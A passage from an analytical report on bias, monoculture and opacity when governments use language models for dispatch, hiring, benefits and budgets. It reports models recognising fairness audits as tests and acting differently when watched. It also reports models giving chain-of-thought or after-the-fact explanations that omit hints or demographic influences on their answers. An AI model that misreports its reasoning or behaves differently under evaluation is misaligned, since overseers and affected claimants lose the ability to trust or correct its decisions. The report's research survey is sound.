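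The effect of someone's background can also depend on how clear the case is. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having them assign one of five priority levels to invented emergency calls. The test used 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin, with different descriptions of the people involved, and ran each version 30 times per model, for a total of 19,800 answers. When the caller described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, these descriptions made almost no difference, with an average gap of 0.015 of a level between paired calls. The average gap was 0.207 in less clear cases, such as loitering or an abandoned bag. These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so random variation inflates them, probably more so in unclear cases.

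Some of the gaps were too consistent to be random. When a caller reported that a man had left a bag at an underground station, nine of the 11 models gave the English version of the call a higher priority if it mentioned signs that he was Muslim, and the average rise across all 11 was 0.385 of a level. When the call was about a man with a backpack who had stood near a monument for half an hour, the same kind of detail lowered the average priority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating of the English version by 1.67 levels. When a woman reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black also lowered the average priority, by 0.22 of a level. It is hard to say whom that favours, because the man attracts less attention from the police but the frightened caller gets less help.

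Guey and colleagues compared mentioning the man's race or religion with not mentioning it, and did not test whether calling him white would have had the same effect. Even so, the difference between clear and unclear calls matters for government, because officials have the most discretion in cases the rules do not settle. An agency that tested a model only on easy cases could miss the bias.

### Dividing a social budget

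Some public decisions, such as setting a budget, involve no individual applicant, so researchers can't test for bias by changing an applicant's name. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 would divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent of the Spanish budget and 14.1 per cent of the German one, whereas European governments spend 40 to 45 per cent. The models gave housing more than 8 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent in actual budgets.

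This is not necessarily bias, since a government may well want to spend more on housing. The comparison with real budgets is also somewhat unfair. The real shares that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán list for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94 per cent. The models also had to allocate money to education, justice and the environment, so part of the shortfall in pensions comes from the list of areas they were given.

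The disagreement between models is more worrying. Claude allocated 25.6 per cent of the Spanish budget to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9 per cent. On a budget of $390 billion, that is about $100 billion against $31 billion. A ministry that asked a model for a first draft would get a very different one depending on its supplier. The draft might also change if the ministry asked again on another day, since DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent in answer to the same prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed nearly the same division for Spain as for Germany, although the prompts described different problems in the two countries. The experiment took place in April 2026, when GPT-4o was about two years old.

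### Newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent models: the proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. They invented twelve files each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put 40 names on every file. The models rated files one at a time, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, for example, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of files, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points.

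Vohra and Ravikiran's tests could have missed small differences. When they planted artificial gaps in their triage data, they reliably recovered the large gaps but not the small ones. For rankings in lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. Hiring ratings still slightly favoured Black names, by 0.047 of a point on a five-point scale. The study changed only names, so its results do not address Törnberg's finding about dialect. Still, it is the best evidence here on recent proprietary models, and it suggests that the gaps by name are now very small. The makers of those models had released newer ones by December 2026.

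The models often identified the request as a test. When the four files in a group were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings are weak evidence of fairness. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described the comparison of names as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the names among files of varying quality, the figure fell to 2 per cent. A test that shows a model several copies of the same file may therefore reveal little about how it handles ordinary work.

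### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters, but the wording of the task may be one that does. Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this result and found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's materials, both effects went in the same direction as in his study, but neither was statistically clear. Lukk required a strict ranking, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so forcing models to choose may explain part of the effect he found.

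Bias also varies with language and model version. Guey and colleagues found that gaps by sex were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while gaps by race were about twice as large in English. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study of résumés in which the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. An agency therefore cannot assume that earlier test results still hold after its supplier updates the model.

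Some conflicts may come from mistakes in the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 of a point. They then found that their schedule had assigned weaker files to Black names. Under the original wording, those files had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the files with white names. When they compared the same files, the effect shrank to 0.01. Swap tests are meant to prevent this error, which a less careful team might have published as evidence of racism.

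### How bias gets into a model

The most obvious source of bias is the text a model learns from. Törnberg attributes the penalty on dialect to this text, which would explain why models from nine organisations in America, Europe and China all share the penalty. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models neglected pensions because people write more about the housing crisis. Rozado adds that a model can carry an association from one subject to another, so a bias can appear in a field where the training text had none.

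Bias can also enter when developers adjust a model with sample answers and people's ratings. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that models favoured women and minorities because developers may have overcorrected at this stage when training them not to discriminate. Törnberg's results fit that explanation. Auditors usually check names, so developers have a reason to correct for them, whereas dialect is harder to notice. Neither study tested the idea directly by comparing a model before and after the adjustment, which only the owner can do for most proprietary models. Developers also increasingly use older models to write the sample answers, and Rozado points out that this can pass a bias on to the next model.

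Agencies have more control over the prompt, although they may have less influence over a supplier's system prompt. They can leave out a person's sex, as Rozado did, but names and other clues will often still reveal it. Telling a model to be fair may not be enough, as the test on GPT-3.5 showed.

The order of the files is another source of bias, unrelated to anyone's background. The preference for the first-listed candidate in Rozado's tests, described earlier, was weak or absent when being selected harmed the candidate. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first file gained 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or sex that they measured. If an office lists its files alphabetically, this effect could produce an ethnic gap, since some surnames are more common in some groups. Rozado recommends running each comparison several times in random order and averaging the results.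 This is easy to do but multiplies the number of requests an agency has to pay for.

### From a changed output to a changed decision

A well-run swap test shows that a name or other detail changed a model's output, but not that anyone would have received a different decision. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about race and sex moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale. If the probability of a "yes" starts at 50 per cent, a shift of that size raises it to 98 per cent. If it starts at 99.3 per cent, the same shift raises it to 99.99 per cent, and the answer is "yes" either way. Similarly, a small change in a rating affects the decision only for applicants close to the pass mark.

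A swap test can also miss bias that affects decisions. If an agency's software deletes every name before the model reads the file, the model will pass any test that swaps names. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from the Texas applications, a simple statistical program could still predict applicants' race and sex from what was left. Removing these details also barely changed the differences in hiring rates between groups. Those differences might reflect real differences in qualifications. A swap test cannot show whether they do, so an agency would have to compare the model's ratings with how well people did the job.

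If an official makes the final decision, the effect of a biased output depends on what the official does with it. She might notice that a summary sounds too cheerful and go back to the notes, or she might trust it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a public budget before and after talking to a politically slanted model. Their budgets moved towards the model's slant, even when it conflicted with their own politics. A council could run a similar experiment on care records by giving some social workers the summary of Mr Smith and others the summary of Mrs Smith, then asking them all how many hours of care to offer.

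## Whether using one model for every case makes bias worse

Monoculture means using one model, or several models that make the same mistakes, for all decisions of one kind. Researchers took the word from farming, where a single disease can wipe out the harvest if every field has the same crop. In government, a bias that once affected only one official's cases could affect every case in the country.

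Using one model for every case does not necessarily produce more errors. Suppose 100,000 eligible people apply for a benefit at ten offices, and each office uses a different model that wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. Together the offices turn away 10,000 eligible people, and they would still turn away 10,000 if they all switched to one equally accurate model. Using ten models gives some protection against a sudden failure, and biases in opposite directions may partly cancel out across the country. But someone who applies only once faces the same average risk either way. The people with most to lose from a single model are those who could otherwise have had their case decided again by a different one.

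### The same refusal everywhere

Creel and Hellman think that an employer who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the people she ignores, because she has no duty to them to run her business efficiently, and they can apply elsewhere. That changes if most employers buy the same screening program and it applies the same arbitrary rule. Exclusion from most jobs or most loans does serious harm, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. Creel and Hellman add that even a rule that helps employers may not justify exclusion on this scale.

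A program can pick up such a quirk by accident. If its training data include only a few graduates of one college, and all of them happened to be bad employees, it may reject every later applicant from that college. An audit by race or sex could easily miss this, because nobody thinks to check the college's graduates as a group.

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to choose at random between equally good programs. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One program finds all of them except Juan, and another equally good program finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer instead picks one of the two at random for each decision, both Juan and Alice will get some interviews, and the employers lose nothing.

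This argument needs adjusting for government. Creel and Hellman limit their claim about isolated refusals to fields with no set criteria for decisions, and they accept that arbitrariness can be wrong in itself where people have other rights, as in criminal justice. Someone who meets the legal conditions for housing benefit has a right to it. An official who refuses her because of her shoelaces wrongs her, even if every other office would have approved her claim. In most public decisions, therefore, an arbitrary refusal is wrong even without monoculture. Monoculture adds to the wrong by removing the ways she could have put it right.

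### How a more accurate ranking can leave everyone worse off

Monoculture may also harm the decision-makers themselves. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy one from a vendor that sells the same ranking to everybody. The set-up would also fit two public funds that each award one grant.

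The firm that chooses second is the one to watch. If both firms use the vendor's ranking, it gets that ranking's second choice. If it has a ranking of its own, it will often get a first choice. When the two rankings are equally accurate, the second firm's average gain from having its own is:

gain = P(the rankings have different first choices) × (average value of a first choice − average value of a second choice, when the first choices differ)

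If both rankings have the same top candidate, the second firm has to take a second choice either way and gains nothing.

A small example shows how this can outweigh better accuracy. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so the correct order has a probability of 8 in 21 and the reverse order 1 in 21. If the firms use separate rankings, they miss the best candidate 11.6 per cent of the time, and the two people they hire are worth 12.41 in total on average. If they share one ranking of the same quality, they miss the best candidate 14.3 per cent of the time and the average total falls to 12.14.

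Suppose the vendor's ranking improves, so that each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by 2.2 instead of 2. The total rises to 12.39, still less than 12.41. Yet each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other firm does. It gets a better candidate when it chooses first, and part of the loss falls on its rival, which has to choose from the remaining candidates. So both firms buy the ranking and end up slightly worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

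They proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but the losses in their own examples are small. With three candidates, the total was about 4 per cent lower than if both firms had used their own recruiters. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. For some patterns of ranking error, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one simulation with 15 candidates the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The loss from sharing is therefore a weak reason for a government to reject a model that is clearly more accurate than the alternatives. These results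 also concern only the quality of the people chosen, not who loses or how often.

### Counting the people who lose every time

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of how often the same people lose:

homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ share expected if the failures were unrelated

The expected share is the product of the separate failure rates. If 10 per cent of people fail at each of two agencies, the expected share is 1 per cent. If 5 per cent actually fail at both, the score is 5. The highest possible score in this example is 10. A score of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

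The researchers tried the measure on older kinds of statistical program, using data on German loans and the American population. In the American tests, three programs predicted whether each person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the programs either all on the same people's records or each on different records from the same source. Training on the same records generally, though not always, led the programs to fail the same people more often. The programs' accuracy hardly changed, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in shared failures.

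The scores were also higher for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores were close to 1. So the programs were repeatedly failing the same people but not the same race. This supports Creel and Hellman's worry about harm that an audit by group would miss.

The results were less clear when Bommasani and colleagues built several programs on one large pretrained model. In tests with photographs of faces, programs that shared the model failed the same people less often than programs trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suspect the shared model was less affected by the peculiarities of this collection because it had learned from so many other images. Their language tests used a model from 2019 and had no individuals in common, so they could only compare groups. These results are limited evidence about agencies that send prompts to the same chatbot.

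### When the number of places is fixed

Raghavan has since become one of the writers more sceptical of objections to monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the objection about exclusion fails in hiring, because the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs.

Their simplest case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking, C misses out when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of orders. C misses out when the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, or when the first hires B and the second prefers A to C. The first firm ranks A top in two of its six orders, and the second ranks B above C in three of its six, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The case where the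 first firm hires B adds another six. C therefore misses out in 12 of 36 pairs, or one third, the same as with a shared ranking.

This calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, as if nobody knew anything about the algorithms or the candidates. In the earlier example with better-informed rankings, sharing an algorithm changed who missed out, but exactly one person went without a job either way.

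A critic might reply that a shared ranking is more dangerous for a disadvantaged group. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs. A group of ten people gets nothing if the shared ranking puts them all at the bottom, and it seems far less likely that 90 separate rankings would all do that. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate rankings can exclude the group without all putting it at the bottom. Even someone whom all 90 firms rank second can go without a job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a whole group, while using different ones might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, sharing one cannot exclude a whole group, whereas using different ones could do so by accident.

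The tests of language models described earlier mostly found small gaps, which would lower a group's share of places without shutting the group out. Using several models does little to reduce such gaps unless the models have different biases. For example, if half of the agencies use a model that slightly favours women and the other half use one that slightly favours men, the national figures may be nearly even.

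Critics also fear that monoculture will leave the same people without a job year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work. Separate rankings can also leave the same person out each year. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, each hires its top choice, and B is left without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still unemployed.

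Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture may even make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results follow directly from one ranking. With many rankings, the outcome depends on how they interact and on which firm hires first. Using one model therefore has an advantage for a government, which can test it thoroughly and correct any bias it finds in every office on the same day. But a supplier's update could introduce a new bias just as quickly.

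They also suggest combining several algorithms into one. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, they compared a single shared estimate of each person's quality with separate estimates for each firm and with a shared average of the separate estimates. The average led to the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, and the single estimate did somewhat worse. The average is still a monoculture, but it uses all the available information for every decision. It is less certain that anyone would pay to build it. To combine the judgements of hundreds of recruiters, for example, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

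The objection to a single model that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that it limits learning. If a research council funds only the projects that its model rates highly, it never finds out how the others would have done, so it cannot tell from its records whether the model underrates a new kind of work. Several councils with different models would probably fund a few of those projects and could learn from the results. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick whichever has done better so far. Over a long enough period, people who all share their results are more likely to miss the better option than people split into separate groups. A council could avoid the problem by funding some lower-rated projects.

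### Benefits without a quota

Hedden and Raghavan concede that their reply depends on there being a fixed number of jobs. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a certain mark, using different algorithms would get more people into work, because a candidate would need a high enough score from only one of them. They find this unrealistic for hiring, because it would mean that using different algorithms creates jobs.

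However, many public benefits work this way. Anyone who meets the legal definition of a refugee qualifies for protection, no matter how many others qualify, and the same is true of most pensions and disability benefits. When an agency wrongly refuses someone, nobody else gets their place. The argument from fixed numbers therefore doesn't cover these benefits, though it still holds for research grants, social housing and capped visa schemes. Hedden and Raghavan deal mainly with fields that resemble hiring and leave others, such as medicine and criminal justice, to future work.

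A person seeking asylum can't usually take the same claim to another authority in the same country, so her second chance is an appeal. Suppose 100,000 eligible people apply, two deciders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of eligible people, and everyone refused the first time appeals. The first decider refuses 10,000 people. If the two deciders' errors are independent, 1,000 of those people lose again on appeal. If both stages use one model and it repeats its errors, all 10,000 do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the general rule for programs trained on separate data. If each has probability q of getting a person's case wrong, then k of them all get it wrong with probability q^k.

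Independence is a strong assumption. It means that someone whom the first decider wrongly refused is no more likely than anyone else to lose at the second stage. This is rarely true, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 80 per cent of eligible people have simple cases, with a 2 per cent risk of wrongful refusal at each stage, and the other 20 per cent have hard cases, with a 42 per cent risk. The average risk is still 10 per cent. But even if the two deciders never influence each other, 3.6 per cent of eligible people lose twice, and nearly all of them have hard cases. More generally, if both deciders wrongly refuse a share q of eligible people and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

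share who lose twice = q² + r × q(1 − q)

With q at 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5 per cent.

Programs trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. Cohen and colleagues describe a small group of qualified people who are missing from the training data. Every program trained on those data may reject them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. With 5,000 records, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Training another program on the same sample may not help. These results concern programs that learn from labelled examples to give yes-or-no answers, but language models are also less accurate about people who rarely appear in their training text.

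Running a language model again on appeal might reverse some refusals by chance. That would help people who were unlucky the first time, but it would do little for someone whose case the model consistently gets wrong.

An appeal can repeat an error even when a person decides it. If a judge reads the same model-written summary of an asylum interview that the first official read, instead of the transcript, she will miss whatever the summary left out. Her decision is independent only if she reviews the original evidence.

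Independence also has a drawback, because an ineligible person who gets a second look has another chance to benefit from a mistake. The table assumes that each model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, whether or not the person is eligible, that it always gives the same answer to the same case, and that everyone who is refused appeals.

| Arrangement | Eligible people refused in the end | Ineligible people approved in the end |
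|---|---|---|
| One model at both stages | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent models, one at each stage | 1% | 19% |
| Majority vote of three independent models, the same three at both stages | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Two independent stages are probably worth the extra wrongful approvals in asylum cases, where a wrongful refusal can send someone back to torture. For a small business grant, the majority vote looks better. These figures hold only if the models' errors are independent, and such models may be difficult to find.

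### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

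Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a link between the two.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models from five companies. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20 per cent received none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75 per cent would have received none. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but the models'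 choices were still far from independent. Presumably, any sensible recruiter would have rejected some of the 20 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of this agreement is excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data, accounting for each question's difficulty. Two models that both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones will agree often, even if they are unrelated. After this adjustment, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

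But difficulty is hard to define. Jo and colleagues estimated it from how many models got a question wrong. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models' errors no longer seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong counted as difficult. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. If all the models in a study share a weakness, researchers will tend to mistake the questions it affects for hard ones.

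An eligible person who is refused twice is harmed just as much if her case was difficult, but the reason it was difficult affects the remedy. If a case is hard for everyone, a second opinion of any kind may not help much, but if it is hard only for language models, a human official might see the answer at once. The penalty on African American Vernacular English that Törnberg found in all 19 models he tested could be an example of a difficulty specific to models. A claimant's letter in that dialect might cause trouble for every model on the market but not for a caseworker who grew up speaking it.

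### What later training does

The second round of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, seems to make models more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open-weight models before and after this training. Each model came from a different provider and was released in 2025 or later. The models read a job advertisement and two invented profiles, then chose one person to interview. The profiles drew on real data for 76 occupations. The researchers gave one person in each pair eight different identities, combining two races, two sexes and two age ranges, and repeated every comparison 20 times per model.

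A person counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent before the second round of training and 17.3 per cent after it. If each model had been equally likely to prefer either person, about 1 per cent of people would have met this definition. If all ten models had always agreed, about half would have, because one person in each pair has to lose.

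Much of the increase in agreement may be an improvement. After the second round, the match between a person's skills, degree and past jobs and the advertised post explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3 per cent. Race, sex and age explained only 1.6 per cent, about the same as before. The models agreed more mostly because they had become better at identifying the stronger candidate. A person who loses to a stronger candidate nine times out of ten has no obvious grounds for complaint.

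The differences between the eight identities are more worrying, because all eight had the same qualifications. Exclusion rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent before the second round and from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent after it. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, which supports Bone and colleagues' conclusion that later training made inequality worse. But the highest rate went from nearly three times the lowest to less than twice, so inequality fell by that measure.

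Most of the gap came from age. After the second round, the models excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants (aged 45 to 58) and 14.5 per cent of younger ones (aged 22 to 35). All ten models were less likely to choose an older applicant, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, and the second round made this bias worse in eight of them. Most of the models slightly favoured women and Black applicants, as in several of the tests described earlier.

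Both simulations concern hiring, where recruiters compare people with one another. When an agency decides whether a claimant meets a legal test, models might agree more because the rules are clearer, or less because the files are longer and messier. The models in Bone and colleagues' study were also small enough to run on a single chip, and agencies often buy much larger ones.

### Whether several suppliers would help

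Buying from several suppliers would protect against some errors. The models that divided a social budget differed widely on pensions, so a ministry that used two of them would at least have learned that the answer depended on the supplier. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, using a variety of models cut the share of applicants with no interview from 75 to about 20 per cent. Using several models would not have removed the penalty on dialect or the bias against older applicants, which researchers found in every model they tested.

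An agency can't tell how different two models are by looking at which companies sell them. Two suppliers may offer services built on the same model, and even unrelated models can make very similar errors, as the Google and Writer models did. An agency that buys the most accurate models from several companies will tend to get the ones that err most alike. Buying them may still be right, because the gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of variety. It did in Kim and colleagues' simulation, where firms hired better employees when they used the latest model from each company than when they picked models at random.

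The same problem arises when an agency uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had some models mark the others' answers to the multiple-choice questions. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. This was often worse when both models came from the same company. A second model's approval of the first one's refusals is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems.

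How an agency divides cases among models also matters. If each regional office uses a different model, two people with identical claims may get different answers because of where they live. Choosing a model at random for each case, as Creel and Hellman suggest for employers, could also lead to different answers for identical claims. A claimant with a legal right to a benefit could fairly object that a computer's random choice decided whether she got it. Using one model for all first decisions and a different one to help with all appeals would be fairer, because everyone would go through the same two stages.

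Even then, people have to appeal. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, when firms chose at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one. When all the firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. The more independent the decisions are, the more it helps to keep trying. In public decisions, that advantage goes to people with a lawyer, good health and enough money to wait for the next hearing.

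Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different employers' biases match. A benefits agency could do something similar before it signs a contract for a second model. It could run both models on old files for which a thorough investigation has established the right answer, and count how often both refuse someone eligible. If the first model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of eligible applicants and the second 8 per cent, both would refuse the same person in 0.8 per cent of cases if their errors were independent. If the overlap were 6 per cent, an appeal to the second model would correct only four in ten of the first model's wrongful refusals.

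## Inscrutable models and secret models

Suppose a benefits agency refuses a claim after an official has read a model's assessment of it. The claimant may face four obstacles if she wants to know why. Even the company that built the model may be unable to work out why it assessed her claim as it did. The company may have information that would help, such as test results or training data, but refuse to release it. It may have since replaced the model, so nobody can run her file through the same one again. And the agency may never have told her that it used a model.

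Critics use "black box" for several kinds of opacity that need different remedies. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds in spam filters, credit scoring and other older algorithms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and opacity that comes from how machine-learning algorithms work and from their scale. A court order can end secrecy and education can reduce ignorance, but neither explains how billions of weights produce a model's output.

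Her category of secrecy should be split in two for government, because a company can hide how its model works and an agency can hide that it uses one. Her list also leaves out the company's power to change or withdraw the model, which isn't strictly a kind of opacity but can make a past decision impossible to re-examine. Research may eventually make models easier to understand. A law or contract can require the company to disclose more and keep old versions available. An agency can end undisclosed use on its own by telling people that it uses a model.

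### Why a model's account of its reasons can be wrong

When asked why it gave an answer, a model can nearly always produce reasons that sound plausible, because its training text contains a huge number of human explanations. But it generates those reasons by the same process as any other text, and nothing in that process makes them match the calculation behind the original answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers at the company, which makes Claude, traced how one of its smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written,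 but had to develop its own way of doing them.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model computes its answer partly from that text. But the text can omit something that influenced the answer, or argue towards a conclusion that was already fixed. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem along with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to produce steps that would lead to it.

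Another Anthropic team tested this on a larger scale in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 usually didn't mention it in their reasoning. Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7 per cent of cases, and the best in 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

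Two of Young's other results matter more for government. When the hint suggested that somebody favoured a particular answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time. An official whose prompt implies that a claim looks weak may therefore get a reply that leans towards refusal, with reasoning that never mentions the prompt. Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an official who sees only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

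These percentages are rough; in related work, Young classified the same cases using three methods and got overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also very different from casework. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. For example, a model gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on objectionable reasoning and then offer an acceptable explanation.

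### A bias that the reasoning did not mention

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring, where an omission of this kind could hide discrimination. They gave models real CVs under different names, with instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When they added realistic details, such as an employer's name, location and culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates.

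The gaps were hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Making the models reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 per cent of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex. They looked most closely at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found no mention there either. Some of those 63 reversals may have been chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap of 10 or 11 points. A rejected candidate who asked for the reasons would have received a plausible explanation that left out race and sex. People also give unreliable accounts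 of their own reasons, so this result alone is not a reason to prefer officials to models.

The researchers then removed most of the bias by editing the model's internal activity. Inside a model, the list of numbers for each token changes from one layer of the network to the next, and researchers call these numbers activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, u, associated with race. For each new file, their program measured how far the activations v lay along that direction and moved them to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

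v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average along this direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other. The midpoint is 2, so the program moves a file at 2.7 to 2, moves a file at 1.2 to 2, and doesn't change their activations in any other direction. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer.

In the four open-weight models they edited, the gap fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The method worked even when the only hint of a candidate's race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This remedy is more promising than telling a model to be fair, but it requires access to the activations, so only the owner can use it on a proprietary model. Someone must also first suspect a particular bias. If a model rejected every graduate of one college, as in Creel and Hellman's example,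 an edit for race and sex would probably not fix that.

### How far researchers can read a model

Nobody can yet determine by inspecting a model why it reached a whole decision, though researchers can explain more than they could two years ago. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what they had traced for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the trace captured only a fraction of the computation. By comparison, the transcript of an asylum interview can run to thousands of words.

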